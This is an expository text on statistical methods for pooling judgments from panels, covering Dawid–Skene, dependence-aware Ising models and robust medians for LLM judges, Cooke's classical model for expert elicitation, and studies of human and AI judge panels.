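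Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and judges 2 and 3 on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two figures that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves judge 1's skill squared:

0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

We can therefore estimate each judge's skill without knowing any correct answers. Judge 1's skill is 0.8, which means 90% accuracy. Judge 2's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, or 80% accuracy, and judge 3's is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, or 60% accuracy.

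The square root also has a negative solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. The calculation needs plenty of items. With 100 items, an agreement rate near 56% has a standard error of about five points. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on 61% of items, judge 1's estimated accuracy would drop from 90% to 80%. If they agreed on 51%, the estimate would be 148%, which is impossible.

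The formula can be badly wrong when error rates are unequal. If three judges each call a random 10% of replies harmful and the rest safe, without reading them, any two of them agree on 82% of replies. The formula then puts all three at 90% accuracy, although their true accuracy on a balanced set is 50%.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more flexible method in 1979, and it is still a standard baseline. It gives each member a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can distinguish a rater who misses harmful replies from one who raises false alarms. It can also handle more than two possible answers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the two-answer version, which works as follows:

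1. Start with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as if they were correct and draw up a confusion matrix for each member. This is a table of how often the member gives each answer when the provisional label is "harmful", and how often when it is "safe". Also record what share of all items is harmful.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, given everyone's votes on it.
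4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the new labels, and repeat until they stop changing.

In later rounds, an item with a 74% probability of being harmful counts as 0.74 of a harmful item and 0.26 of a safe one. Confident labels therefore have more effect on the confusion matrices than doubtful ones.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose that half of all replies are harmful. Ada is right on 90% of harmful replies and 90% of safe ones. Ben and Cleo are each right on 90% of safe replies but catch only half of the harmful ones. Ada calls a reply harmful and the other two call it safe. If the reply is harmful, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. If it is safe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probability that the reply is harmful is therefore 0.225/(0.225 + 0.081), or 74%. Ada's vote outweighs the other two because Ben and Cleo miss so many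 harmful replies that their "safe" votes are weak evidence.

The repetition matters because the first labels overstate the accuracy of the weaker members. For the three judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, comparison with the majority vote gives initial estimates of 88%, 86% and 70%. Judge 3's estimate is too high because its own vote helps decide the majority. With enough items, and with equal error rates on both answers, later rounds gradually bring the estimates to the correct 90%, 80% and 60%.

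Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated judges whose errors were independent, with six judges and 200 items in each run. When all six judges were strong, weighting raised accuracy only slightly, from 99.5% with an equal vote to 99.7%. On a very uneven panel, which included a judge who did worse than guessing, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6%. Dawid and Skene designed the algorithm for these conditions, so the gains show how well it works when its assumptions hold.

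In 2013, Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced an extension called MACE that models careless raters directly. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct answer or ignores the item and follows a personal pattern, such as always choosing the first option. It then estimates how often each rater ignores the item. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) used MACE to build a dataset and included a check on the labels. The researchers collected 18 judgments per item, split them into two groups of nine, ran MACE separately on each group and compared the two sets of labels. With the settings they chose, five raters per item and the least certain items removed, the agreement score was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check cannot detect a mistake that most raters share, because the mistake would appear in both groups.

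### When two judges make the same mistakes

Suppose that a panel consists of one judge with 90% accuracy and two identical judges with 60% accuracy. The identical pair might be one language model under two product names. The good judge agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the pair agree on 100%. Doubling and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 1. The agreement formula then calculates the good judge's skill squared as

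0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256

The good judge's estimated skill is 0.16, or 58% accuracy. For each duplicate, the calculation is 0.16 × 1 / 0.16 = 1, or 100% accuracy. This happens because the duplicates never contradict each other, which independent judges could manage only if they were always right (or always wrong). Log-odds weights would let the duplicates decide every verdict, so the panel would be right 60% of the time, although one of its members is right 90% of the time.

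Partial copying also misleads the formula. If the two weak judges agree on only 80% of items, the formula estimates their accuracy at 89% and the good judge's at 60%, almost the reverse of the true values. Giving each judge an equal vote doesn't fix full duplication either, because the pair always outvotes the good judge.

With only these three judges, the agreement rates fit the wrong answer perfectly, so the error goes undetected. A fourth judge who errs independently would expose it. Four judges form six pairs, so there are more equations than unknowns, and different sets of three should give the same accuracies. If the fourth judge is right 80% of the time, the set with only one of the duplicates gives the correct 90%, 80% and 60%, but the original set, with both duplicates, still puts the good judge at 58%. This contradiction shows that at least two of the judges are not independent.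 Seeded items would also expose the error quickly, since a single mistake proves that the duplicates are not perfect.

In 1984, Shapley and Grofman suggested grouping members who err together into a bloc, finding the best way for the bloc to vote internally, and then weighting it as if it were one member. In the example, the duplicates become a single judge with 60% accuracy, and the 90% judge correctly outweighs it. This works if someone knows which members err together. For AI judges, overlaps in training data and design may be partial or secret, so newer methods try to estimate them from the votes.

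### Modelling dependence among judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way. In their version, each judge has a number for its general tendency to vote "harmful". Each pair of judges also has a number, called a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to vote "harmful" on the same items, even after allowing for the correct answer, and negative if they tend not to.

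Let J be 1 if a judge votes "harmful" and 0 if the judge votes "safe". The log-odds that the item is harmful are then

constant + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

The first sum runs over the judges and is an ordinary weighted vote. The second runs over pairs of judges and counts a pair only when both judges vote "harmful". If two judges often raise the same false alarm, their b is negative, so their joint vote counts for less than their two separate votes added together. In a simpler version, the couplings are the same for harmful and safe items. The second sum then disappears, but the weights in the first still allow for the overlap between judges. Both versions are fitted to unlabelled votes by alternately estimating the labels and the parameters, as in Dawid–Skene.

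Ignoring dependence between judges' votes can reverse a verdict even when the analyst knows every judge's error rates exactly. In an example with three judges, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes "safe" while judges 2 and 3 vote "harmful". A calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the item is harmful, but the correct probability is 4%. This combination of votes is extremely rare on harmful items.

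Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however large the panel grows, even if every judge is better than chance. In their construction, judges facing a harmful item all lean strongly the same way, usually towards "harmful" but sometimes towards "safe". On safe items they lean only mildly towards "safe". An overwhelming vote for "safe" is therefore a sign that the item is harmful, which an ordinary weighted vote cannot take into account. Shapley and Grofman give a simpler example in which exactly one of three members is always wrong, but nobody knows which one, so a unanimous vote must be wrong.

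Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a test on real data with six AI judges, including two Claude models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
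| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Weighting the judges added one to three points, and allowing for dependence added another seven or eight. This is good evidence that the judges' errors overlapped in ways that could be modelled. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers adjusted the methods' settings by hand for best performance. The "correct" answers for toxicity were also pooled, since a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters said so.

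The method assumes that dependence between judges is pairwise and follows the same pattern from item to item. It also needs a lot of data, because with six judges the model with separate couplings has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for Dawid–Skene. It cannot correct the panel with the duplicates, because three judges can produce only eight combinations of votes, too few to determine even the ten parameters of the simpler model. If every judge makes the same mistake, no analysis of the votes alone can detect it.

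### Replacing the average with a robust mean

The methods so far deal with votes. When judges give scores, a single bad one can do much more damage, because an average has no limit on how far one judge can pull it. If two judges give an answer 3 points and a software fault records the third judge's score as 300, the average is 102. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, express the resulting bias as a formula. For a panel of N judges, the average is off by

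(1/N) × Σ (how often a judge fails) × (how far its failed scores are from the truth, on average)

A larger panel does not guarantee a smaller error, because a single judge's failed scores can be wrong enough to cancel the benefit. In practice, software limits this error by rejecting scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, one judge in three can move the average by at most 1.33 points, which is still a third of the scale.

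An evaluation program may record zeros when it cannot extract the scores from a judge's written reply. Acharya and colleagues found that, across 13 AI judges, this happened on 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another, and on as many as 33% for the smallest judge. A judge can also fail by giving nearly everything top marks.

Their remedy, RoPoLL (Robust Panel of LLM Judges), replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median, so scores of 3, 3 and 300 give 3. When judges score several qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, each judge's scores are treated together as one point, so an odd combination can stand out even if each score is plausible by itself. The calculation starts from the average, weights each judge by 1 divided by the distance from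 the current estimate, averages again with these weights, and repeats until the result settles. An outlying judge loses influence only on the item being scored, so the method needs neither known answers nor a record of past performance.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges by replacing some of their scores with bad ones. They measured the root mean square error, which is the typical distance from the reference scores. The results depended heavily on the kind of bad score:

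- When 40% of scores were far off the scale, the average had an error of about 4,951 and RoPoLL had an error of 9.2. The improvement is huge, but an error of 9.2 is still useless on a scale from 0 to 4.
- When 30% of scores were random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks, RoPoLL reduced the error of a panel of small models from about 1.45 to 1.18. One judge almost 18 times the size of the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same conditions.
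- When the bad scores were zeros or reversed versions of the correct scores, the two methods performed about equally well.
- With no bad scores added, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and typically about 1% higher.

Plain averaging was also slightly better when the added errors were random noise around the correct score. RoPoLL therefore protects against a judge that fails badly in one direction, but does slightly worse than plain averaging on a healthy panel.

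The method requires that fewer than half of the judges fail on any item and that the other judges' scores centre on the truth. A panel of three can tolerate one failure per item. If each judge fails independently on 30% of items, two or more fail together on 22% of items, and the method may not protect against their errors on those items. At a failure rate of 3.4%, two or more fail together on only about 0.3% of items.

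Like the average, RoPoLL does not protect against a bias that most judges share. It also fails on the panel with the duplicates. When two of three judges always give identical scores, the geometric median equals their score, so the good judge has no influence.

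## Tests of human experts on questions with known answers

Risk analysts have been scoring members of expert panels against known answers since the 1980s. Governments and companies often need figures that nobody can measure in time, such as how much a melting ice sheet will add to sea levels or what damage an invasive fish will do, so they ask a panel of specialists. Some of these panels also answer questions that the organizers can check. On these questions, most individual experts describe their own uncertainty badly, while their panels usually describe it well.

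### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known method, the classical model, in 1988. It works as follows, as Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain:

1. The organizers write two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones that only judgment can answer. The calibration questions, usually about ten, come from the same field and work like seeded items: the organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
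2. Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives 20, 50 and 90 sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 90.
3. The organizers use the calibration questions to give each expert a statistical accuracy score, which measures how well the percentiles fit the true values.
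4. They also give each expert an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to the product.
6. For each target question, they average the experts' probability distributions, using these weights.

The statistical accuracy score is a P-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% range, so a well-calibrated expert who answers ten questions should miss about one, meaning that the true value falls outside the expert's range. Such an expert would miss three or more only 7% of the time, so three misses give a P-value of 0.07. Four misses give 0.01, and five give 0.002.

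The full score also checks the median. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formula

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, p is the share of true values that should fall in an interval, and s is the share that did. A chi-square distribution converts the result into a P-value. If the ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals, the expert scores 0.83. If they fall 0, 0, 9 and 1, the expert's 90% range has missed only once, but the median was too low every time, and the score is 0.003. Ten questions are enough to detect only gross differences between experts, as Cooke acknowledges, but gross differences are common.

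Within a panel, the highest informativeness score is typically about three times the lowest, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands or millions. An expert therefore can't get a large weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the true values. The organizers usually set the cut-off wherever the pooled result scores best on the calibration questions, and this often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The rule is much stricter than log-odds weighting, which ignores only experts whose accuracy equals chance.

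In one study, nine experts estimated the damage done by species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes of North America. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to less than two billionths. The model gave one expert 65% of the weight, another 35%, and the remaining seven nothing. On the 13 calibration questions, the weighted panel scored 0.93, while the same panel with equal weights scored 0.044, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. The two versions still produced similar median estimates of the damage. They differed mainly in their 90% ranges, which were 34% wider on average with equal weights.

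### How the experts and their panels scored

Colson and Cooke collected 33 such studies from between 2006 and March 2015. Of the 320 experts they scored, only 87 (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. All 320 were established specialists, and reputation predicted performance poorly. In a review of six other panels, experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications but not performance.

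The panels did far better than their members. The table shows how many experts and panels scored above 0.05. The last two rows show two ways of pooling the same experts' answers.

| | Statistical accuracy above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 87 of 320 |
| Panels with equal weighting | 32 of 33 |
| Panels with performance weighting | 31 of 33 |
| Panels that average the experts' percentiles | 15 of 33 |

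The Great Lakes panel was the only one to fail with equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report seven other studies in which every expert failed but the equally weighted panel passed. In the "San Diego" study, for example, the best of eight experts scored 0.03 and the equally weighted panel scored 0.33. Someone who saw only the panel's score would have no reason to suspect that every member had failed.

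The panels passed because most of the experts were overconfident about different values. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their probability distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11, which is wide because the experts disagree, even though each expressed little uncertainty. Averaging their percentiles instead gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and, according to both experts, very unlikely to contain the truth. This explains the poor result in the table's last row.

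Some panels score poorly even when their members' answers are pooled. In 55 of the 58 studies listed in Cooke's 2022 update, the equally weighted panel scored above 0.05. The worst was a panel of five labelled "Spain", which scored about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

### Weighted panels on new questions

Performance weighting has an unfair advantage if analysts test it on the same questions that set the weights. Analysts usually don't learn the answers to the target questions in time, so Cooke and colleagues split the calibration questions instead. They used 80% of them to calculate weights and scored the resulting panel on the other 20%. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten questions.

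The comparison covered 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness) in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be about one in five million. However, equal weighting had the higher mean statistical accuracy, 0.54 against 0.43.

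A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both methods gave believable ranges on new questions. Equal weighting was somewhat more reliable, but its ranges were much wider. In the 33 earlier studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. With a fifth less statistical accuracy and twice the informativeness, a performance-weighted panel would have a combined score 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times that of the equally weighted panel, close to the typical ratio of 1.63 in the 49 studies.

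Performance weighting's better results in 42 studies therefore depend on how much a narrow range is valued. An engineer designing a flood barrier may prefer a range that is too wide to one that is slightly too narrow. An official choosing between two policies may find that a wide range includes both answers and does not help them choose. Equal weighting can produce a wide range because it hides the panel's best members as well as its worst.

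Cooke and colleagues also measured how close each method's median came to the truth, which the statistical accuracy score doesn't directly reward. Their baseline was the simplest method, which averages the experts' medians and ignores their ranges. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted panel's and 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted panel's. The equally weighted panel's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted panel's (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13). Most of the improvement over the baseline came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their full distributions, which doesn't require scoring the experts.

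In one example of the effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of the weighted and unweighted pooled distributions were both close to 200.

The gains from performance weighting varied widely between studies and were largest when the panel had an outstanding member. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, performance weighting typically produced a combined score 2.1 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts mattered less. On the San Diego panel, where the best expert's statistical accuracy was 0.03, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

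The choice of which experts to trust can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version. Seven of these eight received no weight in some versions and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues point out that cross-validation supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

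### Persistent weakness or bad luck

An expert with a very low score might just have been unlucky with the questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each calibration question and randomly reassigned them, one to each expert, so that every scrambled "expert" had answers from several people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels and compared the scores with those of the real experts.

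If some experts are consistently worse than others, scrambling who gave which answer spreads their mistakes across the panel and makes the members look more alike. Scrambling would make little difference if low scores were only bad luck, because the mistakes would already be spread at random. The equally weighted result is exactly the same before and after scrambling, because it doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

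Suppose ten experts answer ten questions. Five of them miss once each and the other five miss five times each, for a total of 30 misses, three on each question. With the simple P-values for missed ranges, the good experts score 0.65 and the bad ones 0.002, for an average of 0.33. After scrambling, everyone has a 30% chance of missing each question, and the average score falls to about 0.19. So if a real panel's average is higher than the averages of nearly all its scrambled versions, its mistakes are concentrated in certain people.

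By chance, two or three of the 49 panels would be above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 were. The probability of this happening by luck is less than one in a trillion. Scrambling also reproduced the panels' lowest scores less well than their highest, so the evidence for persistently weak experts is stronger than the evidence for persistently excellent ones. The researchers estimate that in about a fifth of the studies, the differences between experts may have been just noise. In Cooke's update, which covers 58 studies and 615 experts, the estimate is between a fifth and a quarter.

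The test rules out bad luck on individual questions, but an expert who was tired throughout the session, or who misunderstood what a 5th percentile is, would do badly on every question and still look persistently weak. Evidence over longer periods comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers put the best forecasters from one year into a special group for the next, without telling them. These groups scored better than the ordinary groups in each year the researchers tried this. The result supports the same conclusion as the scrambling test, but more weakly, because the difference was not statistically significant.

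### The dispute over weighting

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that giving persistently weak experts less weight was unlikely to bring significant benefits. Weights are only as good as the measure of expertise behind them, and Bolger and Rowe doubted that anyone could build such a measure that was reliable and valid. They mainly criticized the classical model, but they applied the argument to any scheme in which an outsider assigns unequal weights.

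In a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) objected that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in response, in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, that only experimental evidence can settle the matter.

Almost nobody has checked experts' weights against the target questions, the ones a study is meant to answer. Colson and Cooke report that true values for these questions became available in only two of the 45 studies before 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones. The Great Lakes experts, for example, earned their weights by estimating things such as the year's commercial fish catch, then estimated what the catch would have been if the invading species had never arrived. Cross-validation shows that skill carries over from one calibration question to another, but not that it carries over to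 target questions.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to do the cross-validation. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the panel on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

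Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the panel's forecast for heads is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second. The panel's forecast rises to 68% for heads and falls to 32% for tails, and the analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so every test favours the expert who is wrong about the removed toss.

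Testing on larger blocks of questions reduces this bias, and performance weighting does better in those tests. But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the largest evaluations of it, which use the same combined score the model is designed to maximize. The model's users don't all agree on what that score should reward. Winkler (2015), in *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts*, considered informativeness more important than calibration in most cases, while Hanea and colleagues think a narrow range has value only if it is well calibrated.

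Hanea and colleagues also tried Cooke's weights on their special group of forecasters in 2013–14 and found a slight improvement, which again was not significant. This was a hard test for weighting because the weak members had already gone. They concluded that past performance is a useful basis for weights, but that decision-makers should see the separate opinions alongside the pooled one so that the average doesn't hide disagreement.

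### Weighting forecasters by their contribution

A member's own score doesn't measure how much that member improves the panel's forecast. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure this by scoring the crowd's average forecast with and without a given forecaster and taking the difference. The forecaster's contribution is the average of these differences over all the events they forecast. Forecasters with a negative contribution get no weight in future forecasts, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

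Their score runs from 0 to 100. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it equals

100 × (1 − e²)

where e is the gap between the crowd's forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that two forecasters give an event a 30% chance, a third gives it 90%, and it happens. The average forecast is 50%, which scores 75. Without the third forecaster, the average would be 30% and the score 51, so the third contributes +24. Without one of the other two, the average would be 60% and the score 84, so each of them contributes −9. On an easy event that all three put at 90%, everyone contributes zero.

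People who are right when most of the crowd is wrong therefore score well on contribution. Track records are worse for identifying them, because everyone scores well on easy events and nearly everyone scores badly on hard ones. But contribution depends on who else is in the crowd as well as on the forecaster's skill. If two excellent forecasters always agree, each looks less valuable than they would without the other.

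Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events on a public website. The weights beat both a simple average and weights based on each person's past score. The same was true of professional forecasts of two economic indicators, which the European Central Bank had collected over 53 quarters. With those forecasts, the method could also pick out a small group of the best contributors, whose average was good enough to replace the full panel's. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied the method to several years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament, the method works best when the crowd contains real expertise, from training or from work in teams.

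The method needs no separate calibration questions, since the weights come from forecasts the panel was making anyway. But the weights can't be calculated until the outcomes are known, so the method suits events that resolve within months and is useless for something like sea level in 2100.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medical decisions are simpler to test because doctors often choose between two answers and later evidence can show who was right. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' independent judgments of whether to call patients back for more tests after a mammogram. A majority vote and two related rules caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. The pooled judgments also outperformed the best radiologist.

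That last result doesn't hold for every group. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues pooled doctors' diagnoses either by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis, as the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes. With both methods, the group tended to beat its best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best member beat the group when their accuracy differed widely.

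This is consistent with Feld and Grofman's proof that wider gaps between members, with the same average, can't make a majority less accurate. Suppose three doctors judge independently and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one is instead right 96% of the time and the other two 72%, the average is still 80% and the majority improves slightly, to 90.5%, but the best doctor is now well ahead of it. A hospital that knows which doctor this is should let that doctor decide. Otherwise, it is better off with the vote, because a doctor picked at random would be right only 80% of the time.

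Pooling also helps when there are many possible diagnoses. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Groups of two were more accurate than individual doctors, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* notes that human experts had to decide whether each diagnosis matched the correct one, which is a weakness because their judgments are fallible too. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that pooling also improved the diagnoses of general practitioners, whose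 cases are often poorly defined.

Kurvers and colleagues recommend grouping doctors of similar accuracy, for instance when two radiologists independently read the same mammogram. To do this, a hospital must score each doctor individually before grouping them, and the team planned to study how quickly hospitals could do this scoring.

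## Experiments with panels of AI judges

Tests of AI judges against known answers support pooling less strongly than the tests of human experts do. A panel of AI judges usually does better than its average member, but rarely much better than its best member, and on several tasks it does worse than its best member.

### Three small judges against one large one

In early 2024, researchers who wanted an AI judge usually chose GPT-4, a large model from OpenAI. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instead proposed a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Running all three cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

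In one test, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts matched those of human annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
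| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 on their own. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on two of the sets and 0.006 lower on the other. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing GPT-4, which was poor at this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge instead of comparing the two answers. When they told it not to overthink, its score on the first set rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

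The study's stated comparison is between the panel and GPT-4, and the paper also lists every member's score, so Kohli is not quite accurate in writing that it compared the panel with the average individual judge. But GPT-4 was easy to beat, and the paper's main claim gives little evidence about whether a panel beats its best member.

The panel did better in a second test, which compared judges' rankings of chatbots with public votes on the website Chatbot Arena. The panel's ranking correlated with the public's at 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. Pooling also reduced favouritism. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although the public ranked it fourth. If only one member of a three-judge panel has such a bias, the other two dilute it.

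### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli compared the majority vote of a panel of nine judges with the panel's best member. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the known answer. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, a dataset that specifies which answer in each pair is better.

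Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. For the first three datasets, he measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. He then simulated nine judges that made mistakes at these rates, independently of one another.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
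|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets. On MNLI the panel was ahead by only two items in 1,000, and it had 11 tied votes that the software broke arbitrarily. The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39, which limits the panel to about 2.6 effective votes no matter how many similar judges are added. A panel of five already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

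Pooling was still more accurate than choosing a judge at random. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and the majority vote scored 4.5 points higher.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of these labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity was still a useful signal, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

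Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. Across all 51, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also tended to find contradictions where there were none, which accounted for about half of the 51 failures.

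For comparison, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets. Kohli simulated this panel by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people gave each item. Random draws can't reproduce habits that real annotators share across items, so the estimate may be too high.

### Why choosing different model families did not help

Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn and recalculated the majority vote on MNLI. The panel became more accurate in six cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points. Gemini's own accuracy was about average, but its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.52 with those of GPT-4o, so its vote often reinforced their mistakes. Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini but more useful to the panel. Removing it made the panel slightly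 worse and reduced the effective number of votes more than any other removal.

The evidence against any particular judge is weak. Removing Gemini was the most favourable of nine cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points. The other five helpful removals improved the score by only five to nine items in 1,000.

Limiting the panel to one judge from each model family did not help when Kohli tried it. Kohli kept only the more accurate of the two OpenAI models and the more accurate of the two Meta models, and the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. The two models removed were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, whose mistakes were relatively unlike the others'. Family was also a poor guide to which judges erred together. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44,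 compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families.

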